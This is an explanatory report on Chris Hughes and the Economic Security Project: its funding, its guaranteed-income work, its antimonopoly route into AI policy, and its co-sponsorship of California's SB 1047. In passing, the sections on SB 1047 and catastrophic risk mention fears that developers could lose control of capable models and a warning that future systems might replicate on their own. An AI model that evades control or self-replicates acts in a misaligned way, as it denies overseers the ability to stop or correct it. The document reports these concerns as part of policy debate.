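# Chris Hughes, the Economic Security Project and California's SB 1047

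## What is the Economic Security Project, and what did Chris Hughes put into it?

The Economic Security Project (ESP) is an American advocacy group that campaigns for guaranteed income, meaning regular cash payments without conditions, often aimed at people on low incomes. Chris Hughes, who made a fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, started it in 2016 with Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren. In 2024 its Californian offshoot co-sponsored SB 1047, a state bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models and created a public computing cluster for AI research. In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and works with its author to pass it. The legislature passed SB 1047 that year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Hughes's financial contributions are harder to trace than his role as a founder.

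### Hughes and his fortune

Hughes was one of the Harvard roommates who launched Facebook in 2004. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Hughes, 2026), he was its spokesman and then a product manager until he left in 2007 to direct online organising for Barack Obama's presidential campaign. In 2012 he bought *The New Republic*, a politics and culture magazine that was losing money, and he sold it four years later. In his 2018 book *Fair Shot*, he writes that he failed at it quickly and badly. From 2012 to 2015 he sat on the board of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, mostly in Africa.

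In WBUR's 2018 interview *Facebook Co-Founder Chris Hughes Is Making The Case*, Hughes recalled asking Mark Zuckerberg for something like 10 percent of the young company and getting about 2. That stake was worth nearly half a billion dollars when Facebook went public. Fox Business' *How much is Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes worth?* reports that he had sold his shares by 2012 and that Forbes estimated his wealth at $430 million in 2016, the year ESP began. The $10 million ESP announced at its launch was a little over 2 percent of that, so Hughes could have paid all of it, though this doesn't show that he did.

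Hughes wanted the money to help achieve what he proposed in *Fair Shot*, which was $500 a month for every working adult in a household earning less than $50,000 a year, paid for by higher taxes on incomes above $250,000. This is much narrower than a universal basic income, which goes to everyone.

### The launch

ESP went public on 8 December 2016, a month after Donald Trump's election, with Hughes, Foster and Warren as co-chairs. Foster was an organiser who had run digital campaigning for the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Warren was an academic who had moved into organising. The three published a statement of belief with more than 100 signatures, which Basic Income News printed in full. The signers named automation, globalisation and the growing influence of finance as forces changing work, and committed to research and experiment on how cash programmes might operate and who would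 pay for them. They claimed only that cash "might be" the best way to give people financial security.

The signers included Robert Reich, a former labor secretary; Andy Stern, a former union president; and Sam Altman, who then ran the startup fund Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI (Coren, 2016, *Would a universal basic income fix US economic inequality?*). Fear of automation had drawn many people in technology to basic income. Hughes was already moving away from the automation argument, and told Coren that the cause of the crisis mattered less than the fact that the economy was broken in 2016.

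The group said it would put $10 million into such work over two years. Six grantees shared the first instalment, a little over $500,000:

- The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, would model the effect of cash payments on the whole economy and study public opinion.
- The Center for Popular Democracy, an advocacy group, would explore campaigns to strengthen the safety net.
- The Niskanen Center, a libertarian think tank, would compare ways of designing a payment.
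- The Alaska Group American Center would fight cuts to the yearly dividend that Alaska pays its residents out of oil wealth.
- The Chesapeake Climate Action Network would study whether cities could fund a dividend by pricing carbon.
- GiveDirectly, on whose board Hughes had sat until the year before, was starting a 12-year trial in Kenya with about 26,000 recipients.

So on launch day about a twentieth of the headline sum had a destination. The rest was a promise.

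### Did Hughes bankroll it?

The launch documents do not say whose $10 million it was. Economic Security Project (2016) announced that it "will invest" the money and, in the same notice, asked readers to donate to the fund. Niskanen Center (2016), in a press release as one of the grantees, wrote that ESP was "committing" it. Neither wording shows whether ESP already had the money, had pledges for it or still hoped to raise it. Coren, in the most specific account, reported the same day that the funds came from both individuals and foundations. A donor profile, Inside Philanthropy's *Chris Hughes*, also says that ESP raised the $10 million, and that Hughes helped "to create and fund" the group.

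The fullest account of ESP's early backers, Inside Philanthropy's *Who’s Helping Push the Idea of a Basic Income* (May 2019), reports that Hughes used his fortune to help launch the organization. The Omidyar Network (the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder) and Google.org (Google's charitable arm) were early funders, and the Hewlett Foundation and the Future Justice Fund of Mike and Kaitlyn Krieger joined them. The Rockefeller, Joyce and Goldhirsh foundations also gave money, as did individuals such as the investors Roy Bahat and Albert Wenger. Two years later, Inside Philanthropy's *Why Do Big Tech Givers Like Guaranteed Income So Much* reported that Hughes had used part of his fortune to found ESP "alongside other donors".

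None of the sources consulted states how much of the $10 million was his.

The figure is hard to find for ordinary reasons. A private foundation must list its grants in a public tax return, but Hughes had no foundation when Inside Philanthropy profiled him, and individuals who give directly file nothing that the public can see. ESP was also a "fiscally sponsored" project in its early years, meaning that an existing charity received and managed its money. MacArthur Foundation's *Hopewell Fund*, in its entry for a 2019 grant, identifies that charity as the Hopewell Fund of Washington. Hewlett Foundation's *Hopewell Fund* still described this arrangement in November 2020. A month later, Hewlett Foundation's *Economic Security Project* recorded a $1 million grant in ESP's own name, so the group was probably independent by about then. Anything Hughes gave in the first years most likely passed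 through Hopewell's accounts, mixed with gifts to many unrelated projects.

Economic Security Project's *Funding Disclosure* (2022) lists Hughes among 19 funders but gives no amounts. The group's *Our Supporters* sorts donors into bands by how much they gave in 2024, the year of SB 1047. Hughes and his husband, Sean Eldridge, are in the top band, "$1,000,000 or more", along with the Ballmer Group and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. This is the only figure for his giving to ESP in any of these sources, and it is a minimum for what the couple gave.

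The bands allow a rough check, at least for 2024, on the claim that Hughes "bankrolled" ESP. Counting each of the other listed donors at the bottom of its band, they gave about $6.8 million together. ESP would have been smaller without Hughes that year, but it had plenty of other income. The claim could still be true for 2016 and 2017, since he may have put in most of the first $10 million and no published number rules that out. The evidence shows only that he started ESP and helped to pay for it.

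Hughes has also put work into ESP. He still chairs it, and describes the job as setting strategy with the executives, managing the board and assisting with fundraising. Money that he helps raise from the Hewlett Foundation is a real contribution to the group, but it isn't his own money. Descriptions of ESP as a Facebook founder's project tend not to distinguish the money he raises from the money he gives.

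### What the early money bought: Stockton

The best-known result of ESP's early spending is a trial in Stockton, in California's Central Valley. In October 2017 Foster announced a $1 million grant to the city's mayor, Michael Tubbs, and a local coalition to show what a guaranteed income would do there. Her account, Economic Security Project's *Why We’re Investing in Mayor Tubbs and Stockton* (2017), acknowledges that many of the people around ESP became interested in the idea because they worried about robots taking jobs. Tubbs learned of it from Martin Luther King Jr.'s last book, which called for a guaranteed income, and saw it as a remedy for existing poverty. Foster wanted the trial to produce stories as well as data because she thought successful social movements need both.

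In February 2019, 125 adults in Stockton began receiving $500 a month on a debit card. The organisers chose them from neighbourhoods where the median household income was at or below the city's median of $46,033, so a recipient's own earnings could be higher. A systematic review of such trials, *Effects of guaranteed basic income interventions on poverty‐related outcomes in high‐income countries*, classes Stockton as a randomised controlled trial with 325 participants, which leaves about 200 people who received no payments for comparison. The researchers surveyed participants before the payments started and again after six and twelve months, and measured 14 outcomes, most of them related to health.

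The cash payments cost $62,500 a month, or $1.125 million over the 18 months first planned, slightly more than the founding grant. KQED reported that most of the project's $3 million budget came from ESP. If that is right, ESP contributed well over its first $1 million.

The two evaluators, Stacia West and Amy Castro, approached the trial as a question of public health. *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency* (West and Castro, 2023) starts from earlier research that links swings in monthly income to heart disease, depression and cognitive decline. In Stockton, they found that recipients had steadier incomes and less anxiety and depression than the comparison group. Recipients were also more likely to find work, contrary to the common fear that free money makes people idle.

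The spending data support the same conclusion, but they are incomplete. Food made up roughly 40 percent of purchases on the cards, home goods and clothing 24 percent, and utilities 12 percent. Recipients moved about 40 percent of the money off the cards into bank accounts or cash, where nobody tracked it, so traced food purchases account for only about a quarter of all the money paid out.

Stockton is decent evidence that $500 a month helped its recipients over a year, but weak evidence about a national programme. The sample was small and came from one city, much of the data was self-reported in surveys, and paying 125 people can't change a town's rents or wages, as paying everyone might. The trial was more successful politically. Tubbs went on to found Mayors for a Guaranteed Income, a network that had about 50 members by 2021, and Economic Security Project's *Timeline* counts more than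 100 local trials across the country by 2022.

### The "hush money" charge

Some critics on the left distrusted the project because of who funded it. Douglas Rushkoff, a writer on media and technology, had supported basic income until he visited Uber's headquarters in 2016 to tell the staff that their company was draining the economy. To his surprise, they seemed to agree, and one of them suggested basic income as the answer. Rushkoff (2018), in *How Silicon Valley Came to Support Universal Basic Income*, names Hughes and Altman among the prominent backers of basic income and calls the policy "hush money".

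Rushkoff's argument behind the insult was that the cash ends up with companies like Uber. He said these companies grow by taking value from drivers, customers and suppliers until those people have too little left to keep the business going. A government payment gives them more to spend, but in his view the companies then collect that money too. The owners keep their ownership, and everyone else becomes a consumer on an allowance. Rushkoff wanted people to have assets instead. He suggested that a company might give 10 percent of its shares to the workers who supply its labour, and another 10 percent to the towns whose roads it uses.

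Inside Philanthropy's 2019 article on ESP mentioned the charge and reported that the team did not seem too worried by such criticism. Hughes had faced a milder form of it in April 2018, six months before Rushkoff's essay appeared. At Chatham House, a policy institute in London, the chair asked him why anyone should paper over inequality with cash when they could deal with its causes. "Well, we should," he replied. He said that guaranteed income was not a complete solution, that monopoly power and the dominance of finance also needed attention, and that people like him should pay more tax to fund the payments. He also suggested a fund that would pay everyone a dividend, paid for by a surtax on companies that profit from personal data, though he admitted he had more questions than answers about it. Foster and Warren answered the suspicion about Silicon Valley differently, by tracing guaranteed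 income to King and other twentieth-century Black thinkers.

Hughes has held to this position. OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024) quotes him as hoping people would learn from the recent trials that a guaranteed income "will not work alone".

Rushkoff's charge looks weak as a description of Hughes's motives. Hughes had sold his Facebook shares years before, he wanted to tax his own class, and in May 2019 he publicly called for the government to break Facebook up. Rushkoff's economic point is stronger. A tax on high incomes takes money from the top before the payments send some of it back, so the cash does not simply flow in one direction as he supposed. But the tax leaves ownership of the companies where it was, and Hughes had little to offer on ownership beyond a half-formed idea about data. Inside Philanthropy raised the issue of donor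 influence in 2021. Rich donors who pay for a reform campaign, even a good one, gain a say in which reforms get a hearing, and Hughes's candour about his luck does not change that.

### Three bodies with similar names

ESP is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. In 2018 the circle around its founders added a second organisation, Economic Security Project Action (ESP Action), a separate corporation under section 501(c)(4), which covers "social welfare" groups. ESP Action's California affiliate, Economic Security California Action (ESCAA), co-sponsored SB 1047. Teri Olle directs ESCAA.

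The split exists because the law treats lobbying by the two kinds of organisation very differently. A 501(c)(3) may lobby only if lobbying is not a "substantial part" of its activities. Because that phrase is vague, most such charities can opt for a fixed scale based on their annual charitable spending: 20 percent of the first $500,000, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. On that scale, a charity that spends $10 million a year may spend up to $650,000 on lobbying, with no more than a quarter of that going to urging the public to press legislators. A 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates at all. In exchange, its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

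A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit for its social purpose and may do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction. The public generally cannot learn donors' names from the tax returns of either kind of organization.

The charity can pass money to the lobbying group only with restrictions, and any of it that the group spends on lobbying counts against the charity's own lobbying allowance. A gift to ESP is therefore not a gift to ESP Action or ESCAA. The million dollars or more that Hughes and Eldridge gave in 2024 appears on a list of support for ESP's programmes, which doesn't show how much, if anything, they gave to the lobbying side.

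## Why did a guaranteed-income group take up AI policy?

ESP came to AI mainly through its campaign against monopoly. Hughes played down fear of automation in the early years, though it was a concern from the start and seems a more natural reason for a group that wants to give people cash to take up AI. That fear also has no obvious connection to a bill about safety tests and computing clusters.

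### Automation

The argument from automation to basic income is that as machines take over more tasks, employers need fewer people, and wages shrink as a share of what the economy produces. Most people live on wages, so unless the state pays them an income that does not depend on a job, the gains go to the owners of the machines and everyone else gets poorer. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Cash Guarantee for All Has Philanthropy Buzzing* (2017) quotes Elon Musk as saying that there would be fewer and fewer jobs that a robot could not do better, so some kind of basic income was "going to be necessary".

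ESP's founders and early supporters knew the argument well. Foster was a fellow at the Institute for the Future, a research organisation in Palo Alto, and PBS SoCal's *Facebook Co-Founder, Chris Hughes, and Labor Expert Natalie Foster* introduced her as an expert on how technology changes work. The signers of ESP's *Statement of Belief, Signed by 100+ Leaders* (2016) included the computer scientists Pedro Domingos and Moshe Vardi, a founding researcher of the machine-learning group fast.ai, and two people from the research arm of Altman's Y Combinator, which later started its own basic-income pilot in Oakland. One supporter, writing on ESP's site around the launch, wanted a universal basic income ready in case "a tsunami of technological change comes ashore".

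Hughes preferred to argue for a basic income from present conditions rather than forecasts about automation. "Enough with the robots already!" he wrote in a 2017 op-ed for *The Hill*, a Washington political newspaper. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he argued that people already needed a basic income because nearly half of Americans could not find $400 in an emergency. In a radio interview that Economic Security Project reposted, he said that 40 percent of jobs were already "contingent", a category in which he included part-time work, independent contracting and driving for Uber. That definition is broad, since plenty of part-timers have steady jobs, but his complaint was still about the quality of existing work.

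In a Huffington Post article that Basic Income Earth Network quoted, Hughes wrote that a full basic income would probably be necessary one day to cope with automation and global trade. He thought it was out of reach for now because paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost almost $3 trillion, so he proposed a $1,000 tax credit instead. His later plan in *Fair Shot* also fell short of a full basic income. It offered $500 a month to people in work, which would help a cashier with an unexpected bill but would be poor insurance for someone whose job has gone for good.

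There was also a political reason to stop using automation to argue for basic income. The writer Matthew Yglesias, also quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, warned that talk of basic income as a fix for "science-fiction labor-market scenarios" drew attention away from real fights over wages and the safety net. Hughes's $400 argument avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on such scenarios.

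Automation therefore explains a good deal about who signed up in 2016, but much less about the group's work on SB 1047 in 2024. A group worried mainly about robots taking jobs would ask for cash, retraining or a tax on capital, and the bill included none of those.

### From Facebook to the Antimonopoly Fund

The second route began with Hughes's old company. In *It's Time to Break Up Facebook*, published in May 2019, Hughes (2019) described his last visit to Mark Zuckerberg, in the summer of 2017, then listed what had gone wrong since: careless handling of users' data, a slow response to Russian agents and fake news, and a relentless drive to capture people's attention. He had not worked at Facebook for a decade but felt "a sense of anger and responsibility". He called Zuckerberg's power "unprecedented and un-American" and wanted the government to split up the company and write new rules for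 the industry.

That October ESP launched a $10 million Antimonopoly Fund. ESP attributes the fund to Hughes's public stand and says it was meant to move the issue of runaway corporate power "from the margins to the mainstream". The Ford Foundation was a major backer. According to Inside Philanthropy's *A Funding Intermediary Goes to Bat for Government-Run Options in Local Economies* (2024), Ford had committed at least $3.75 million to ESP's antimonopoly work since 2019. Some of that may have come after the original $10 million, and neither ESP nor Inside Philanthropy gives Hughes's own share.

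Monopoly matters to a guaranteed-income group because a monthly payment is worth less if a landlord or a drug company can raise prices to absorb it. Rushkoff had said more or less the same about Uber. ESP later found a good example in rent. *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (Chao, 2026) cites research on RealPage, whose pricing algorithm let corporate landlords coordinate. Renters paid about 4 percent more, or $70 a month on average. For a tenant in the Stockton trial, an increase of that size would have taken 14 percent of the $500.

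The step from there to AI is well documented, down to the staff. Becky Chao, who wrote ESP's main AI papers, was its director of antimonopoly when she introduced a research event with Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, which Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Antimonopoly Thinking to Pursue Social, Racial and Economic Justice* recorded. On 25 October 2023, Hughes himself discussed AI at an ESP event with Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor who directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Congressman Ken Buck attended. Economic Security Project's *Antimonopoly in the Age of AI* (2023) lists the remedies they covered:

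- Structural separation would stop one corporation from controlling several stages of AI development, from making chips to selling apps.
- Non-discrimination rules would stop a platform from favouring one provider over another.
- A public option for AI would guarantee access for scientific and research purposes.

ESCAA announced SB 1047, including its plan for a public computing cluster, three and a half months later. So ESP was discussing public AI, with Hughes on stage, before the bill existed. The event notice doesn't connect him to the drafting.

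### Public options

ESP was developing the third remedy, the public option, more widely at the time. It defines a public option as something the government provides or procures, available to all, alongside private alternatives. Taylor Jo Isenberg, ESP's executive director, likes to cite libraries, the post office and public schools as examples. She told Inside Philanthropy that the work was an "outgrowth" of what the group had learned from fighting monopoly, and that besides restraining dominant firms, "we can also build things".

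Ford gave $1 million in 2023 to start this work. By February 2024 ESP had a Public Options for America Fund, which split half a million dollars among ten grantees chosen from more than 50 proposals. Its other backers included the Omidyar Network and the Marguerite Casey Foundation. The grants that Inside Philanthropy described went to public wind power, child care and the manufacture of insulin. Computing was an unusual and far more expensive addition to that list.

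### The case for public computing

Teri Olle, ESCAA's director, made the argument when the bill appeared, and Chao has since explained the economics behind it. The argument starts from the fact that training a large AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Olle said in Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024) that people with brilliant ideas in science or medicine cannot pursue them without that computing power.

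Chao argues that competition in AI depends on a few gatekeepers that provide chips and cloud services, though she concedes that consumers see a lively market with plenty of cheap models and applications. Many of these gatekeepers also sell models and applications, so a startup may have to rent its machines from a rival. The rival can then raise the price, restrict access or favor its own products. Investment deals between model developers and cloud companies may worsen this bottleneck.

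If that is right, a few firms have a large say in who builds AI and for what purpose, and they will tend to choose profitable purposes. A public cluster would give others another way to develop AI. Senator Wiener promised that startups, researchers and community groups could use CalCompute to take part in developing large-scale systems. The federal government already runs a similar program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), through which American researchers and educators apply for computing power, data and training. California included CalCompute in a later law, SB 53, in 2025.

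### Objections

Cost is the obvious difficulty. ESCAA did not say what the cluster would cost when it announced the bill, and chips age quickly, so the state would have to keep buying new ones. Chao cites forecasts of the investment needed for AI data centres that range from over $600 billion between 2026 and 2030 to as much as $8 trillion by 2030. If California spent $1 billion, that would be about one six-hundredth of the lowest forecast and one eight-thousandth of the highest.

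Supporters can reply that the cluster need not match private spending. Chao has in mind work such as medical research and benefits administration, and a university team studying a disease or a county trying to process claims faster needs a small fraction of what a leading lab uses. This is a good answer for research but a weaker one to the complaint about power, because a cluster of that size would not change who makes the decisions about the most capable models. When Wiener talked of large-scale systems, he promised more than a modest cluster could deliver.

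A public cluster also has to buy its chips from the same dominant suppliers, so the state would reduce the cloud companies' power while adding to the chipmakers' sales. ESP's answer is to use several tools at once. Its *Building a New Political Economy for AI* (2024), which came out of a workshop with 35 experts, combines public computing with structural separation, antitrust enforcement and government purchasing that favours competition. That is coherent, but the cluster by itself does little about concentration in chips.

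ESP's own principles raise two further problems. ESP defines a public option as open to everyone, but computing power is scarce, so somebody has to decide who gets it. NAIRR does this by application, which makes it more like a grant programme than a library. ESP also complains that data centres push up household electricity bills, and a public cluster is a data centre too. A small one would add little to demand, though, and the state could make it pay its full share of grid costs, as Chao wants private operators to do.

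Public computing looks like a sensible subsidy for research that the market neglects, but its supporters have a much harder time showing that it would shift power in the industry.

### Concentrated power and catastrophic risk

Many other backers of AI safety law fear that a very capable model could help someone build a weapon or attack critical systems, or that its developers could lose control of it. They think the danger comes from what the model can do, so it would be just as real if a charity had built it.

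The two camps can still want the same law. Both favour making the largest developers test their models and disclose the results, one because those models are the most dangerous and the other because those companies are the least accountable. Both have reason to protect employees who report problems, and Economic Security Project asked in 2024 how to support such whistleblowers. Limiting the duties to the biggest models suits both camps, since it spares small competitors. The public cluster can also serve both, because outside researchers need computing power to check the companies' safety claims.

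Antimonopoly campaigners and people worried about misuse disagree about how many people should be able to build powerful AI. An antimonopoly campaigner wants more developers to have access to large-scale computing. Someone worried about misuse may prefer a few closely watched firms, because each new developer adds a place where a dangerous model could leak or go without proper testing. Safety rules can also entrench those firms if compliance is expensive, and breaking up a cloud company does not make a hazardous model safe. SB 1047 avoided most of this conflict by combining duties for the largest developers with access to computing for everyone else.

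The alliance has since spread to labour issues. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, known for warning about extreme risks from AI, signed a letter asking Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law (Economic Policy Institute, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*, 2026). Encode AI, a youth-led safety group, also signed.

### What ESP wants now

By 2026 ESP was again making an argument about automation, this time with data. Chao cites a study in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to others. In another study she cites, average wages fell by 4.5 percent at firms able to replace labour with AI, compared with firms that could not. She calls this research preliminary and treats the eventual scale of job losses as unknown.

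Her brief proposes a cash income floor for displaced workers. She adds that employers should not use the payments to justify replacing people or to shut workers out of decisions about AI, a condition that ESP's critics in 2018 might have welcomed. She also wants to fix unemployment insurance, for which only 26 percent of unemployed workers had applied in 2022, and to separate health cover from employment. The brief also proposes an "AI dividend", modelled on Alaska's oil dividend, to pay people for the data that trains the models. Hughes had suggested a similar idea at Chatham House eight years earlier.

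The cash part is far from being achieved. The New Republic pointed out in July 2025 that basic-income trials usually pay no more than about $1,000 a month, too little to replace a job. Politico's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026) noted that the income floor went beyond anything California's legislators were considering.

The market-power proposals were closer to becoming law. In April 2026 ESCAA was sponsoring Wiener's BASED Act, which would stop companies from favouring their own products on their sites. OpenAI had just published a plan for sharing the gains from AI, including a public wealth fund. Olle told Politico that she had not yet seen the company support policies of that kind. Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed ESP's founding statement, and ESP's California affiliate now publicly criticises the company.

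The Economic Security Project's path to AI policy was less direct than its *Five places to start on the AI transition* (2026) suggests. In it, Isenberg describes the group as having spent a decade "at the intersection of technology and people's economic lives", but for several of those years its co-founder was telling people to forget about the robots.

### What Hughes says

Hughes's 2025 book, *Marketcrafters*, offers a theory for much of this, though AI is not its main subject. He defines marketcraft as a deliberate, state-led effort to organise markets for social or political ends. On PBS's *Firing Line* in June 2025, he described the project as a war on the verb "to intervene", which he thinks makes government sound like an emergency room. He prefers to compare government to a gardener.

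Hughes's favourite case is the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender founded in 1932. Under the banker Jesse Jones, it helped make the 30-year mortgage possible and later financed aircraft and synthetic rubber for the war. Hughes also writes about William Simon, a committed libertarian who ended up allocating fuel between regions as Richard Nixon's energy chief. When the interviewer, Margaret Hoover, asked whether this was just economic planning under a new name, Hughes said no. He said the United States had never seriously tried central planning, but both parties had often steered markets towards political goals. He admits that marketcraft often fails.

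When Hoover asked Hughes about AI, he did not mention a public computing cluster, though one would fit the theory well. He said his concern was "primarily around catastrophic risk", by which he meant weapons, war, hackers and some of the "more out there" worries about the singularity, the idea of runaway machine intelligence. He said he really liked SB 1047, which he described as a bill that would have made companies test their models for catastrophic dangers and then relied on the courts. He also warned against too much regulation and said he used AI models dozens of times a day.

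Hughes and ESP support the same bill but emphasize different things. Neither ESP's 2024 paper nor Chao's brief discusses catastrophic accidents, which Hughes puts first. But he gave the interview the year after the veto, and in 2023 he had talked about AI as a monopoly problem, so we can't be sure from the interview what he thought when ESCAA took up the bill.

When asked where he would apply marketcraft first, Hughes chose housing, groceries and care. According to Economic Security Project's summary of his 2026 *New York Times* op-ed, he argued that the Federal Home Loan Banks should lend more for apartment buildings, which he thinks could add 200,000 homes a year at no cost to taxpayers.

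## What did the group do for SB 1047, and what came of it?

ESCAA wanted SB 1047 to create a public computing cluster and ban price discrimination by AI and cloud companies, two provisions that had little to do with catastrophic risk. Before passing the bill, legislators removed the pricing rule and kept only planning for the cluster. They weakened the safety duties but left them in the bill, which Newsom vetoed.

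### What the bill required

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power to train. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of that, so the bill covered no model then known to exist. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it gave the model further training, also counted as a developer if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

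The duties were meant to prevent "critical harms". These included chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that caused mass casualties, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human oversight and the conduct would have been a crime if a person had done it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

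Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with secrets blacked out. Before release, it had to test for critical harms, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours, and it could not punish employees who reported dangers. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

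The Attorney General could sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. But those penalties applied only if the violation had caused injury, death, theft or damage, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its tests without causing such harm or an imminent threat risked a court order rather than a large fine.

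### What changed on the way

The bill was stricter in April, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Developers had to decide before training a model whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, and if they found that they could, they had to certify that finding under penalty of perjury. Industry groups called this a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee answered that developers who could not rule out the danger could still train the model, with safeguards, but the Assembly committee removed the mechanism in June.

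| | April 2024 | June 2024 | As passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Fine-tuned models | No separate threshold | 3×10^25 operations | 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| State oversight | New division in the Department of Technology | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |
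| Pricing rules | Yes | Yes | None |
| CalCompute | Department of Technology to create it | The same, with a promise to move it to the universities | Consortium to plan it, if funded |

ESCAA was mainly interested in the provisions in the last two rows. The pricing rules would have required companies selling access to covered models or large computing clusters to publish uniform prices and avoid unlawful discrimination between customers. Cluster operators could still have offered discounts to universities and non-commercial researchers. The Senate committee quoted ESCAA's argument for the rules at length. ESCAA made the same gatekeeper argument that Chao made later, and named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the companies able to give favoured customers better terms than start-ups got.

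The final bill had no pricing section. Its numbering skips from 22604 to 22606, with nothing where the rules had been.

The final version of the CalCompute clause lost most of its substance. It set up a 14-member consortium to write a "framework" for the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2026. The report had to estimate the cost, suggest funding sources and propose a way of choosing users, and the consortium was to place the cluster within the University of California if it could. If Newsom had signed the bill, California would have had only a plan for a cluster, and only if legislators later set money aside for it in a budget act.

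No available document shows who drafted either provision, but there is fairly good circumstantial evidence of ESCAA's influence. Two of the remedies from ESP's October 2023 event, non-discrimination rules and a public option, were in the bill when Wiener introduced it. The Senate committee also used ESCAA's words to explain why the pricing rules were needed. ESCAA was probably the main advocate of both provisions.

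### Three co-sponsors

The other co-sponsors cared more about extreme risks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund contributed the scientific warnings, including one from METR, a group that tests AI models, that future systems might be able to replicate on their own. The fund is tied to the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts and executives ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode AI, explained the safety duties and stressed that they would not burden small start-ups.

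ESCAA's contribution was the argument about market power, which gave Wiener something to offer people who doubted the catastrophe scenarios. It worked on at least one opponent, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that dismissed the safety rules as a response to "imagined threats" but praised CalCompute.

The records are imprecise about which part of the organisation co-sponsored the bill. The Senate analysis names ESCAA in its summary but lists the parent group, Economic Security Project Action, among the supporters.

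### ESCAA's campaign

Economic Security California Action announced the bill on 8 February 2024 with a release that was mostly about CalCompute. The headline and opening sentence were about the cluster, and the safety tests appeared at the end of the first paragraph. Olle promised breakthroughs in health care, technology and disaster response.

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. In its statement the next day, Economic Security California Action (2024) put "sector-wide preventative safety measures" first and the CalCompute cluster second. Olle said the cluster would serve researchers and start-ups that don't have hundreds of millions of dollars to invest.

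Her tone sharpened as opposition grew. Replying to corporate critics in a 28 June statement from Economic Security Project Action (2024), she accused them of spreading misinformation and using "their monopoly power and massive budgets" to sway legislators. She argued that social media had already shown what happens when the industry regulates itself.

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the vote as 48 to 16, and the Senate's vote to accept the changes the next day as 30 to 9. FastDemocracy's copy of the bill record, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, also shows 48 Assembly votes in favour, but JURIST's *California lawmakers approve legislation that lays groundwork for AI regulation* (2024) reported 49 to 15.

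That day Olle welcomed CalCompute as "a new public cloud computing infrastructure" in Economic Security California Action's press release, *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024). The release did not make clear that the bill by then provided only for a plan.

Hughes seems to have played no public part in any of this. ESCAA's releases on the bill do not mention him, and Olle speaks for the group throughout. Hughes praised SB 1047 on *Firing Line* the following June, after the veto.

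### What the opponents argued

The broadest claim was that the bill would drive AI companies out of California. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led the business coalition against the bill. Its *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) cited an analysis by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI-related industries would shut down or leave. The prediction is hard to reconcile with the bill's thresholds. Wiener pointed out that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have no new duties, and almost none could spend $100 million on training a single model.

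The argument about open models was better. Many start-ups build on large models that other companies release for anyone to download and modify. CalChamber argued that if the original developer can be liable for what others do with its model, it may stop releasing models openly, and start-ups would then lose access to models they build on, even if the law didn't apply to the start-ups themselves.

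The Assembly committee's figures supported part of this. According to leaked figures, which the committee treated with caution, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that training data. Yet under the bill the original developer kept some responsibility for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing power as the original training used. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range of fine-tuning.

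Amendments eased the problem. In June the committee limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, so an open model would need no permanent kill switch. The final bill also replaced the June version's "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care". But a company that released an open model would still have had to consider what others might turn it into.

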